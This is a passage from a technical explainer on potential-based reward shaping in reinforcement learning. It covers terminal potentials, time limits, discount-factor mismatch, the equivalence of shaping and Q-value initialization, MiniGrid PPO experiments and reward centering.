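The same argument restricts the form of the bonus. If all policies collect the same total, every action in a state s must have the same value, v(s), under the bonus alone. The bonus plus γv(s′) must then average v(s) over next states, so with Φ = −v, the bonus has the same average as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It can therefore differ from potential-based shaping only by an S′-redistribution, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's policy-ordering theorem. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities cannot rely on redistribution.

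The converse also applies only to a single bonus that must suit every reward. It is consistent with the safety of positive scaling, because doubling a reward means adding a bonus equal to that reward, and this bonus differs between tasks. The original proof further requires wide freedom in choosing the transition probabilities. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* report that later work obtained a similar result under weaker assumptions.

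The converse does not cover bonuses that depend on the history of an episode. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Grant Forbes and colleagues, generalized reward matching, which takes any bonus and subtracts all of it before the episode ends, corrected for discounting. With γ at 0.9, for example, the method can cancel a bonus of 1 by subtracting 1/0.9², or about 1.23, two steps later. The learner gets the guidance early, and the return of the finished episode does not change.

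### Zero potential at terminal states

The end term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change which policy is optimal when a policy can influence where or when a run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with zero potential, one action leads to g₁, which has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other leads to g₂, which has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The original reward favours g₂. After shaping, entering g₁ earns 1,000γ and entering g₂ earns 100 + 10γ, so the shaped reward favours g₁ whenever γ is above about 0.1.

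A single terminal state can cause the same problem. If the goal on the chain had a potential of −2, entering it would contribute 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 to the return, excluding the constant −Φ(s₀), so the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping term of the final move to zero. This does not solve the problem, because the sum then ends in γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁), which depends on the last state before the terminal one. Setting the potential of the terminal state to zero removes the end term, because the shaping term of the final move then subtracts the potential of the state before it.

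This rule can produce odd rewards for single steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use minus the scaled distance to the goal as a potential, in a grid where stepping into lava ends the run. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The discounted shaping total is the same whether a run ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never optimal, but a learner has to discover this from the task reward. Positive potentials instead make the final step into the goal less attractive. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) therefore cap their learned potential at 0.9 when the goal is worth 1.

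The terminal condition is easy to overlook. In *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026), a policy places capacitors on a chip and receives a reward only for the finished layout. Yang argues that any potential preserves the optimal policy because the shaping sum depends only on the endpoints. But the policy chooses the final endpoint, the finished layout, so without discounting, shaping adds that layout's potential minus a constant to the return. Shaping improved the simulator's score by 10.8 per cent on the larger grid, but the theorem does not guarantee that it left the best layout unchanged.

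### Runs cut off by a time limit

Many training set-ups stop a run after a fixed number of steps, wherever the robot is. Grześ treats the last state of such a run as terminal and sets its potential to zero for that run. The state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it and continue.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the potential at the cut-off and accept a small remainder. They cut episodes off at 324 steps and set γ to 0.99, so the remainder is at most about 0.04 times the largest potential. Shaping can therefore change the difference in return between two policies by at most twice that amount. With an earlier cut-off or no discounting, the remainder could be large enough to reorder policies.

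The right treatment depends on the purpose of the limit. If the task itself ends after 324 steps, Grześ's rule makes the cancellation exact. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm usually adds the critic's prediction of the return that would have followed. An accurate critic for the shaped reward predicts V − Φ, so adding its prediction cancels the leftover potential, and the potential at the cut-off should be kept.

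### The discount factor and changing potentials

The γ in the shaping term must be the one the learner uses for its returns. If the designer uses a different value γ′, each step adds an extra (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′), which acts as an ordinary reward for visiting s′ and can change the ordering. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on tasks written in a formal logic, warns that some learners for such tasks discount only at steps that make a particular kind of progress, but the shaping terms must still be discounted at every step to cancel.

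The potential itself may change during training, for instance because a program learns it from data. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if the designer evaluates each potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the robot arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The shaping reward then subtracts the same potential when the robot leaves a state that it added when the robot arrived, and the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀) as before. Devlin and Kudenko show that the learner can converge even if the potential has not, contrary to what others had argued. Their demonstrations include random potentials that never stabilise.

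The timing matters because revising the potential between the robot's arrival in a state and its departure can break the cancellation. Suppose the robot arrives in s₁ when the state's potential is 0.9, and the designer then lowers it to 0.5. If the shaping reward subtracts only 0.5 when the robot leaves, the return includes an extra 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.36 that no later step cancels.

Algorithms that store old transitions and train on them again face a similar problem. Müller and Kudenko recompute the shaping rewards of all stored transitions whenever their potential changes. According to Bahrpeyma, this is sound at any given moment if both terms use the current potential, because the result is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. If only the arrival term is updated, the terms no longer cancel. Even with consistent recomputation, the shaped reward keeps changing during training, and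 the theorem does not establish whether the learner's value estimates can adjust quickly enough.

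## How shaping changes learning while the ordering stays fixed

Potential-based shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, so it affects training through an algorithm's estimates, making them more or less accurate at the start. For an algorithm that stores its estimates in a table, this is the only effect.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state and action, which is its current estimate of the optimal action value. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

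error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds α times this error to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. The shaped learner starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping term with every reward. The unshaped learner receives only the original reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both process the same sequence of moves, they make the same change to the same entry every time.

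The proof is by induction. At the start, the unshaped table is higher by Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Suppose this still holds after some number of moves. In the unshaped learner's next error, the extra Φ(s′) inside the maximum contributes γΦ(s′), and the extra Φ(s) in the current entry contributes −Φ(s). The shaped learner's table lacks both amounts, but its reward includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, and the tables still differ by Φ(s) after the update.

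On the chain of three states, with potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, suppose the shaped table starts at 0 and the unshaped table starts at the potentials. The robot waits once at s₀. The shaped learner's error is its shaped reward, −0.081. The unshaped learner's error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81, which is also −0.081. With α = 0.5, the entry for waiting at s₀ becomes −0.0405 in the shaped table and 0.7695 in the unshaped table, so the two still differ by 0.81.

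The learners must also choose actions in the same way. They do if they follow what Wiewiora calls an advantage-based policy, in which the probability of each action depends only on the differences between the action values in a state. Always taking the highest-valued action is one such policy, and so is the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for an occasional random action. A designer whose learner stores its values in a table can therefore get the whole benefit of shaping by using the potential as the starting values.

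Starting values can greatly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. If they are too low, the search may take time exponential in the number of states and actions, because nothing in the value table steers the agent away from moves that have led nowhere. In deterministic environments, starting with values that are too high reduces this to polynomial time, because each fruitless move lowers its own entry and the agent turns to moves it has tried less often. Since every valid potential gives the same policy ordering, two rewards with the same ordering can differ this much in how long an agent takes to first reach the goal.

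Even with a perfect potential, learning speed can depend on the learner's starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so that the best action in each state was worth 0 and the others less. A table of action values that started at 0 converged quickly, but tables that started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, every untried action looks better than the best one the learner has tried. When they start at −1, a poor action can look better than the others after a single try, and the learner can keep preferring it. The appendix of *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) similarly attributes the speed of ε-greedy learning to how optimistic the starting values are relative to the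 potential.

### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence fails for policies that depend on absolute values. For example, a learner that explores at random whenever its best estimate is below 0.5 would explore at s₀ with the shaped table but not with the unshaped one. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training, since a table can start from only one potential.

Neural networks complicate the equivalence between shaping and initialization because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Adding Φ(s) to a network's output as a fixed term would preserve the equivalence exactly, since the errors and gradients would match. Training the network beforehand to output roughly Φ would not, because its parameters would differ from those of the shaped network and later updates would spread to other states differently. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming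 the equivalence for nonlinear networks. Wiewiora left continuous states as an open question, but suggested that shaping might help there because a potential can be a function that the learner's representation cannot express.

Reward normalisation is another exception. Many implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns. Shaping changes that spread, so it also changes the size of the task reward in every update. For example, if shaping doubles the spread, the normalised reward for reaching the goal is halved.

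### What the critic has to learn

PPO has no table of action values, so shaping affects its policy through the advantages that the critic helps to estimate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the corresponding identity. If the critic for the shaped reward equals V − Φ, its TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the TD error of the critic V under the original reward. PPO's advantage estimates are weighted sums of TD errors, so they match as well. The identity requires zero potential at terminal states, correct treatment of the time limit and rewards without normalisation.

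A new critic usually predicts values near zero under either reward. It must learn V without shaping, or V − Φ with shaping. If Φ is close to V, the shaped target is also near zero, so the critic has little to learn and its first advantage estimates are nearly right. If Φ is a poor guess, the critic may start further from its target than without shaping.

The critic may also be unable to represent V − Φ. Suppose an agent sees only the squares around it, while the designer computes the potential from the full map. Two positions can then look identical to the agent but have different potentials, and the critic can at best learn an average for the pair. But the shaped reward also gives the agent information about its position it would otherwise lack. Whether shaping helps depends on which effect is larger.

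### Two potentials in a grid with lava

Shaping can make an agent learn more slowly, fail to learn within the training budget, or settle on a different policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar provide evidence on the first two from 160 PPO runs, with ten random seeds per condition. They registered their conditions, measures and tests before each experiment. Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and use a 9-by-9 grid in which a barrier with a single opening separates the start from the goal. In SimpleCrossing the barrier is a wall, and in LavaCrossing it is a line of lava that ends the episode on contact. The map changes at every reset. The reward is 1 minus a small penalty for the steps taken if the agent reaches the goal, and 0 otherwise.

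The agents have no memory and see a patch of either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. The straight-line potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. The shortest-path potential uses the length of the shortest route around the barrier instead. Both are therefore −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The potential does not cancel exactly at the 324-step limit, so shaping preserves the policy ordering only approximately.

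Each run lasted three million steps. The main measure is the area under the success curve, which averages the agent's success rate over training. A run counts as "never learned" if its final success rate was below 10 per cent. "Early deaths" is the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| Task and view | Potential | Mean area | Final success | Never learned | Early deaths |
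|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| Lava, 7×7 | Straight-line | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
| Lava, 7×7 | Shortest-path | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| Lava, 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 of 10 | 0.187 |
| Lava, 5×5 | Straight-line | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 of 10 | 0.582 |
| Lava, 5×5 | Shortest-path | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | 0.430 |
| Wall, 7×7 | None | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 | – |
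| Wall, 7×7 | Straight-line | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 7×7 | Shortest-path | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | None | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Straight-line | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5×5 | Shortest-path | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3 of 10 | – |

The statistical test measures how often randomly dividing the 20 runs into two groups of ten would produce a difference in mean area at least as large as the observed one. The p-values are corrected for the number of comparisons. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line potential with both views (p = 0.014 and 0.010). It also beat the unshaped reward, though the evidence was weaker with the larger view (p = 0.0499) than with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from the unshaped reward.

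The unshaped agents failed mainly because they did not find the opening. In the five runs that Khabibullaev and Dandekar analysed, most failures after the first 100,000 steps were time-outs, and in 88 per cent of the time-outs the agent was still on the near side of the lava at the end. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential ignores the barrier and so can reward an agent for walking up to the lava far from the opening.

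With the wall and the larger view, the unshaped agents already did so well that shaping had little to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential reduced the mean area from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). This is the study's clearest case of slower learning, since all ten runs still learned the task. The shortest-path potential had a lower mean because three runs failed completely, while the other seven did well. Its difference from no shaping was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

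### Why shaping increased early deaths

With zero potential at terminal states, a step into lava earns a positive shaping reward of about 0.5 when the agent is halfway to the goal. The actor-critic identity explains why the effect is greatest early in training. A new critic predicts 0, so the fatal step has a TD error of about +0.5 and the update makes that step more probable. A trained critic predicts V + 0.5 just before the step, so the TD error is 0.5 − (V + 0.5) = −V, which correctly penalizes the agent for the return it loses.

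Early deaths rose with both potentials and both views, although Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat these comparisons as exploratory. They were more frequent with the straight-line potential, perhaps because it leads agents up to the lava and also rewards the final step into it. With the smaller view, agents with the shortest-path potential died more than twice as often as unshaped agents but still learned much faster. On a physical robot, such deaths would be costly even if the final policy were excellent.

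A designer might try to discourage these deaths by lowering the potential on squares next to the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered it by 0.118 in ten runs with the straight-line potential and the larger view. Both the area (0.47 against 0.45) and the rate of early deaths (0.563 against 0.533) barely changed. Because the terminal potential has to stay at zero, the change adds 0.118 to the fatal step's shaping reward instead of penalising that step. It also penalises the opening, which has lava beside it.

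### The per-step term and the runs that looped

The shaping reward for an ordinary step has two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress, while the second, the *per-step term*, is present even if the agent stands still. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, an agent that turns on the spot at the start receives 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, compared with about 0.1 from the per-step term in a successful run of 20 steps. With discounting, the idle run loses this apparent advantage because its shaping rewards total about 0.96, compared with 1 for a run that reaches the goal.

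PPO, however, trains on individual rewards, normalised by their scale, and on advantage estimates that give most weight to the next few steps, rather than directly on that discounted total. The per-step term therefore seemed a plausible cause of the three failed runs with the wall, the smaller view and the shortest-path potential. In those runs, almost every training episode timed out. The agents moved in loops and collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

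Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states. The agent then loses up to 0.01 per step by standing still. The shift also reduces the reward for reaching the goal. The shortest route is 12 moves long, so the shaping term subtracts about 0.92 from the final step, whose task reward is at most 1.

Shifting the potential did not stop the loops. When the final policies always took their most probable action, they looped in 47 per cent of test episodes, against 41 per cent before the shift. Two of the ten runs with the shifted potential never learned, compared with three for the original potential and none without shaping. The per-step term alone therefore does not explain the failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, which they did not test: the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small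 view, and shaping may affect reward normalisation. They chose the shift experiment after seeing the earlier results, and ten runs are too few to detect a modest improvement.

The study used one PPO configuration on two small grids and did not tune it for each reward. It also did not separate the benefit of frequent rewards from that of extra information. The shortest-path potential comes from the full map, which the unshaped agents never had access to. Giving the distance directly to the critic would have been a useful control. The registered test of whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less found no detectable difference.

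### Matching the potential to the starting values

A constant shift has more predictable effects in Q-learning. If every entry starts at Q_init, the first error for a move is R′ − (1 − γ)Q_init, where R′ is the shaped reward. The entry rises if R′ is above (1 − γ)Q_init and falls if it is below. Ideally, moves to a higher potential would raise their entries and all other moves would lower them or leave them unchanged. To bring this about, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to every reward except the last, and choose

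b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where r is the task's ordinary reward per step.

A grid experiment tested the formula with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For a starting value of 1, the formula gives a shift of b = 0.05. Runs reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting value. A mismatch of as little as 0.05 per step was enough to make runs that would have learned quickly miss that limit, even though all these rewards order policies the same way.

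Because the shift leaves out terminal states, it creates a large reward or penalty at the end of a run. With a reward of −1 per step and starting values of 0, b is 1 and the potential falls by 20, so the final step gains 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, so an ordinary square receives this gain if the run stops there. A table indexed only by position cannot link the gain to the time limit. Some runs kept returning to such a square, while others with the same settings converged very quickly.

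Results with neural networks were less exact. Müller and Kudenko also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network, on two classic control tasks. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the network solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked best, as the formula suggests. In Cart Pole, where every step gives a reward of 1, shifts of zero or below beat training without shaping, and the exact value of a good shift mattered little. Positive shifts left performance close to zero. A network's estimates for unvisited states also change during training, so the shift has no single starting value to match.

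If potentials are positive, the per-step term also gives a negative shaping reward to a step that raises the potential by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. For example, at γ = 0.95, moving from a potential of 0.90 to 0.94 gives 0.95 × 0.94 − 0.90 = −0.007. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially with progress. With a suitable shift, the smallest step that earns a positive shaping reward is then the same size everywhere.

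### Using the learner's own values as the potential

If the ideal potential is the optimal value function, a learner might use its current estimate of that function instead. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to a constant η times the current value estimate. At any moment this is ordinary shaping, but the potential changes as the estimate improves. They prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply.

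They prove that learning converges when values are stored in a table and η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The learned value of each state then approaches its original optimal value divided by 1 + η, but the gaps between the values of its actions stay the same. With η = −0.5, for instance, two actions in a state originally worth 9 and 8.9 would have learned values of 18 and 17.9.

They then trained DQN on 40 Atari games for ten million steps, with six non-zero settings of η and five seeds per setting. With the best setting for each game, shaping improved the score by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and reduced it in six. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results makes the method look somewhat better than it would if the setting were chosen in advance. Either version may still have been improving when training ended, so these results only cover learning speed and performance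 within ten million steps.

Overall, η = 2 worked best, although the proof covers values only up to about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The source of the gain is also uncertain. In the simplest case, where the learner estimates state values from one step at a time, the method is equivalent to removing the shaping, dividing the reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same factor, which triples it when η = 2. A Q-network's updates contain another term that depends on the advantages, but some of the improvement could still come from the larger effective learning rate.

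### When shaping reduces the samples needed

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and colleagues prove that a rough guess at the optimal values can reduce exploration. They start from an algorithm that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely taken. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ for each state and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than βṼ. They then scale the bonuses by the guess and cap the algorithm's value estimates at βṼ.

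Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, where the optimal value is 0.8, and the guess for the square to its left is 0.1. With β = 1.5 and no immediate reward for the move, going left is worth at most 0.15. After a few tries the algorithm stops going left, so it never has to explore the squares beyond. The main term of the bound on regret, the total return lost during learning, grows with the square root of the number of states that the guess cannot rule out this way, rather than of all states. In simulated mazes, the gain was accordingly larger when half the maze was irrelevant than when there was only one way to go.

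However, Gupta and colleagues do not add a potential-based term to the reward. Their bound shows how much a good potential can help an algorithm designed to exploit it, but it does not apply to PPO or DQN, which explore largely at random.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, address those algorithms more directly, for deterministic environments. They analyse a simple planning procedure. At each step of a run, it tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one at random to the end of the run m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions and runs of T steps, this costs T²Aᵏm steps in total, or T²Aᴴ with

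H = k + log m / log A

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H at which an algorithm finds the optimal policy at least half the time. H is about T if a single sequence of T actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing, but it grows only with the logarithm of T if every optimal action earns 1. Across 155 benchmark environments, the effective horizon was a better predictor than earlier theoretical bounds of how many samples PPO and DQN needed.

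Exact shaping cannot turn the first kind of task into the second, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as a way to do so, because all unsuccessful runs tie in the first task but rank by how many optimal actions they contain in the second. Exact shaping also cannot change the effective horizon. The procedure compares full returns, and exact shaping lowers these equally for every continuation from a given state, so the procedure makes the same choices from the same samples.

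They also trained PPO and DQN on 77 shaped versions of MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted changes in sample requirements with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. If the shaping is exact, the predicted changes can come only from the formula that bounds the effective horizon, which depends on the absolute size of the values. If it is not exact, they may come from potential left over at the time limit, which discounting does not shrink because the experiments use γ = 1. The results are evidence that shaping changes learning speed, but they do not explain how two rewards with exactly the same ordering come to differ in that speed.

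### Slow learning, failure and different final policies

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) argue in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* that a bad potential can slow learning but cannot change its end point. They computed the best policy in a three-state task under four potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward, and found the same policy each time. This confirms the theorem, but the calculation involves no learning. The claim is reasonable for tabular Q-learning, provided the learner keeps exploring and gradually lowers its learning rate. Müller and Kudenko likewise expect random moves to eventually free their stuck runs.

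The claim is less secure for PPO. Once a policy repeats a loop with near certainty, almost all of its data come from the loop, and it may never gather the experience it needs to learn to leave. The looping runs in MiniGrid had not recovered by the end of their budget of three million steps. Whether they would have recovered with more training is unknown, so they are not evidence of a different end point.

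An experiment can show that shaping led to a different final policy only if it runs until both learners have stopped improving. *RECREG* (2026), which studies agents that must obey safety rules, comes closest to this. On one grid, an automatically generated potential caused the main algorithm to level off below the best performance and a second algorithm to collapse to the safest policy, which earns no reward. Another shaping scheme based on the same idea improved the results of both algorithms, so the choice of potential mattered. But the learning curves come from only one grid, and the algorithms might have improved with more training.

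Shaping could also change the final policy without making it worse. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally short, but the potential is higher along one. Both routes remain optimal after shaping, but the learner will probably try the one with the higher potential first. Once it follows that route reliably, switching would not increase its return under either reward function.

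## Discounting: how the time horizon separates equivalent rewards

Suppose a robot can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after three steps. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9³ × 2 = 1.458, so waiting is better. At 0.7, it is worth 0.7³ × 2 = 0.686, so taking the 1 is better. The preference switches where 2γ³ = 1, at γ ≈ 0.794. The reward function is the same throughout, so the switch comes entirely from the discount factor.

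Lowering the later reward from 2 to 1.5 moves the switch to a discount factor of about 0.874. At 0.9, waiting is better under both the old and new reward functions, and since there are only two possible trajectories, the two functions order all policies the same way. At 0.85, waiting is worth 1.228 under the old function and 0.921 under the new one, so they order every pair of policies in opposite ways. Reward functions that are ordering-equivalent at one discount factor may therefore not be at another.

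### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

If the designer builds a shaping term with γ′ and the learner discounts with γ, the potentials along a run no longer cancel. For a run that starts in s₀ and ends in a state with zero potential, the shaping terms add up to

Σ γᵗ[γ′Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ′ − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁)

The first part is the same for every run from s₀. The second is a discounted sum of the potentials along the way, so it depends on the path. In a long run through states with potentials near 1, the sum approaches 100 at γ = 0.99, so a mismatch of only 0.01 changes the return by about 1.

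Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with three states, to which we add numbers. A robot can go straight from the start to the finish for a reward of 1, or pass through a halfway state for rewards of 0 and then 1.2. The designer shapes this reward at a discount factor of 0.9, with a potential of −3 at the halfway state and 0 elsewhere. Entering the halfway state now gives a reward of −2.7, and leaving it gives 4.2.

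| Discount factor | Straight route, either reward | Halfway route, original reward | Halfway route, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 |

At a discount factor of 0.85, the original reward still favours the halfway route, but the shaped reward favours the straight one. The difference of 0.15 is the discount mismatch of 0.05 times the potential of 3.

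### Inferring a reward with the wrong discount factor

The same mismatch can mislead anyone who infers a reward from behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator discounts at 0.9 and an analyst assumes 0.85. The demonstrator behaves identically under the original and the shaped reward, so the analyst fits the same reward in both cases. But the original and shaped rewards favour different routes at 0.85, so the fitted reward must get the route wrong in at least one case.

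A smaller mismatch between the discount factors would be just as harmful if the potential were larger. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for any two different discount factors, however close, in any environment where actions affect the next state. The fitted reward can be about as far from the true one as a nearly unrelated reward. The result holds for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

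This result is a worst case, because it allows rewards with enormous potentials that nobody would write down. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards might avoid the problem, provided the set still contains the true reward. But a mismatch in discounting is almost certain in practice. Published estimates of how people discount vary widely. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate also cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, a pattern that no single value of γ fits.

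### Rebuilding a reward for another discount factor

A designer might want to change the discount factor and keep the same optimal behaviour. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves theorems about transferring incentives across discount rates. One simple construction uses the optimal value function V\* at the old discount factor γ. For a new discount factor γ₂, it sets

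R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + (γ − γ₂)V\*(s′)

This works because R₂ + γ₂V\* equals R₁ + γV\*. The old optimal action values therefore satisfy the new task's Bellman equation, so the same actions stay optimal.

An agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three states on the way to the later reward have values of 1.62, 1.8 and 2. To keep the value of waiting the same with a discount factor of 0.7, the designer adds a reward on entry to each state equal to 0.2 (the difference between the two factors) times its value. These added rewards are 0.324, 0.36 and 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.324 + 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.49 × 0.4 + 0.343 × 2 = 1.458, the same as with a factor of 0.9.

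The construction does not preserve the whole policy ordering. Suppose the robot can also give up partway and receive no further reward. Under the original reward, giving up at the first state and giving up at the third both return 0. Under the rebuilt reward, they return 0.324 and 0.772. A learner that still makes such mistakes would therefore get different feedback about them. The construction also requires the designer to know the optimal values in advance.

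### The shorter horizon inside PPO

A common rule of thumb is that a discount factor of γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. PPO's advantage estimate has a shorter horizon because it sums TD errors with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. Schulman and colleagues point out that a TD error is a shaped reward with the critic as its potential. The advantage estimate is therefore the return of this shaped reward, discounted by γλ instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, γλ is 0.9405 and the horizon is about 17 steps.

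Cutting off later shaped rewards does no harm if the critic is exactly right. Shaping with the true value function moves all the consequences of an action into its immediate reward. Later rewards then have an expected value of zero whatever the action, so cutting them off removes only noise. Schulman and colleagues conclude that λ below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate. If the real goal is undiscounted return, γ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic.

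When the critic is inaccurate, two rewards that are equivalent at γ can produce different updates, because they are generally not equivalent at γλ. Suppose two learners have the same critic, and only one of them receives a shaping term. Their advantage estimates differ by

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σ (γλ)ˡΦ(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁)

This is the same sum as for mismatched shaping, with γλ as the learner's discount factor. The first part is the same for every action in a state, so it does not change the expected update. The second part depends on where the action leads, and it is generally zero only when λ = 1.

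In the three-state example, suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 0.95, and a new critic predicts 0 for every state. The estimate for the first move of the halfway route is 0.855 × 1.2 = 1.026 under the original reward and −2.7 + 0.855 × 4.2 = 0.891 under the shaped reward. The estimate for the straight route is 1 under both. A policy that initially chooses each route with equal probability will, on average, shift towards the halfway route under the original reward and towards the straight route under the shaped one, although the halfway route is better under both. This error disappears once the critic learns that the halfway state is worth 4.2 under the shaped reward.

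### Constant offsets in endless tasks

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), which is 100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The policy ordering does not change, but the learner has to estimate much larger numbers.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows how discounted values can obscure the differences between states that a learner needs. A process cycles through states A, B and C, earning 3 on the step from A to B and nothing on the other steps, for an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.8, the states have values of 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The differences between states have hardly changed, but each value now includes an offset of 100, the average reward divided by 1 − γ. If the learner's estimates are off by 2 per cent, the errors are as large as the differences.

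Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. The learner stores the offset shared by all its values as one number and uses its value estimates only for the differences between them. Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a queueing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on how many servers are free. They measured the size of the learned values in the states the agent met near the end of training. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increased this size from 268 to 1,434 without centering, and from 0.42 to 0.51 with it. Performance got worse as γ approached 1 without centering, but not with it.

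The experiments also included five versions of the task, made by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Standard Q-learning behaved very differently across the five, while Q-learning with centering behaved much the same. Since the offset is a form of potential-based shaping, Wiewiora's result about starting values helps to explain this. Adding 8 to every reward at γ = 0.99, with a table that starts at 0, is equivalent to leaving the rewards alone and starting the table at −800, which is far too pessimistic. Adding −8 is equivalent to starting it at 800, which is far too optimistic.

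A neural network usually has a bias term in its output layer, which could in principle absorb the offset. Naik and colleagues argue that this works less well than centering because the network learns the bias together with all its other weights. Evidence from larger networks supports them. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on 15 endless versions of simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of three million steps for each combination of algorithm and task. They then added 100 to every reward, which shifts all values by 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and subtracted the 100 when scoring the results.

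The average reward was lower with the offset in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. In 13 of them, the final policy was worse than acting at random. In HalfCheetah, a running task, with resets when the robot flipped over, PPO lost 70 per cent of its advantage over a random policy and TD3 lost 96 per cent. Subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects. Reward centering completely removed the harm from the offset. These experiments keep the policy ordering exactly the same, so they are some of the clearest evidence that ordering-equivalent rewards can produce very different policies within the same training budget.

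### Offsets when runs can end

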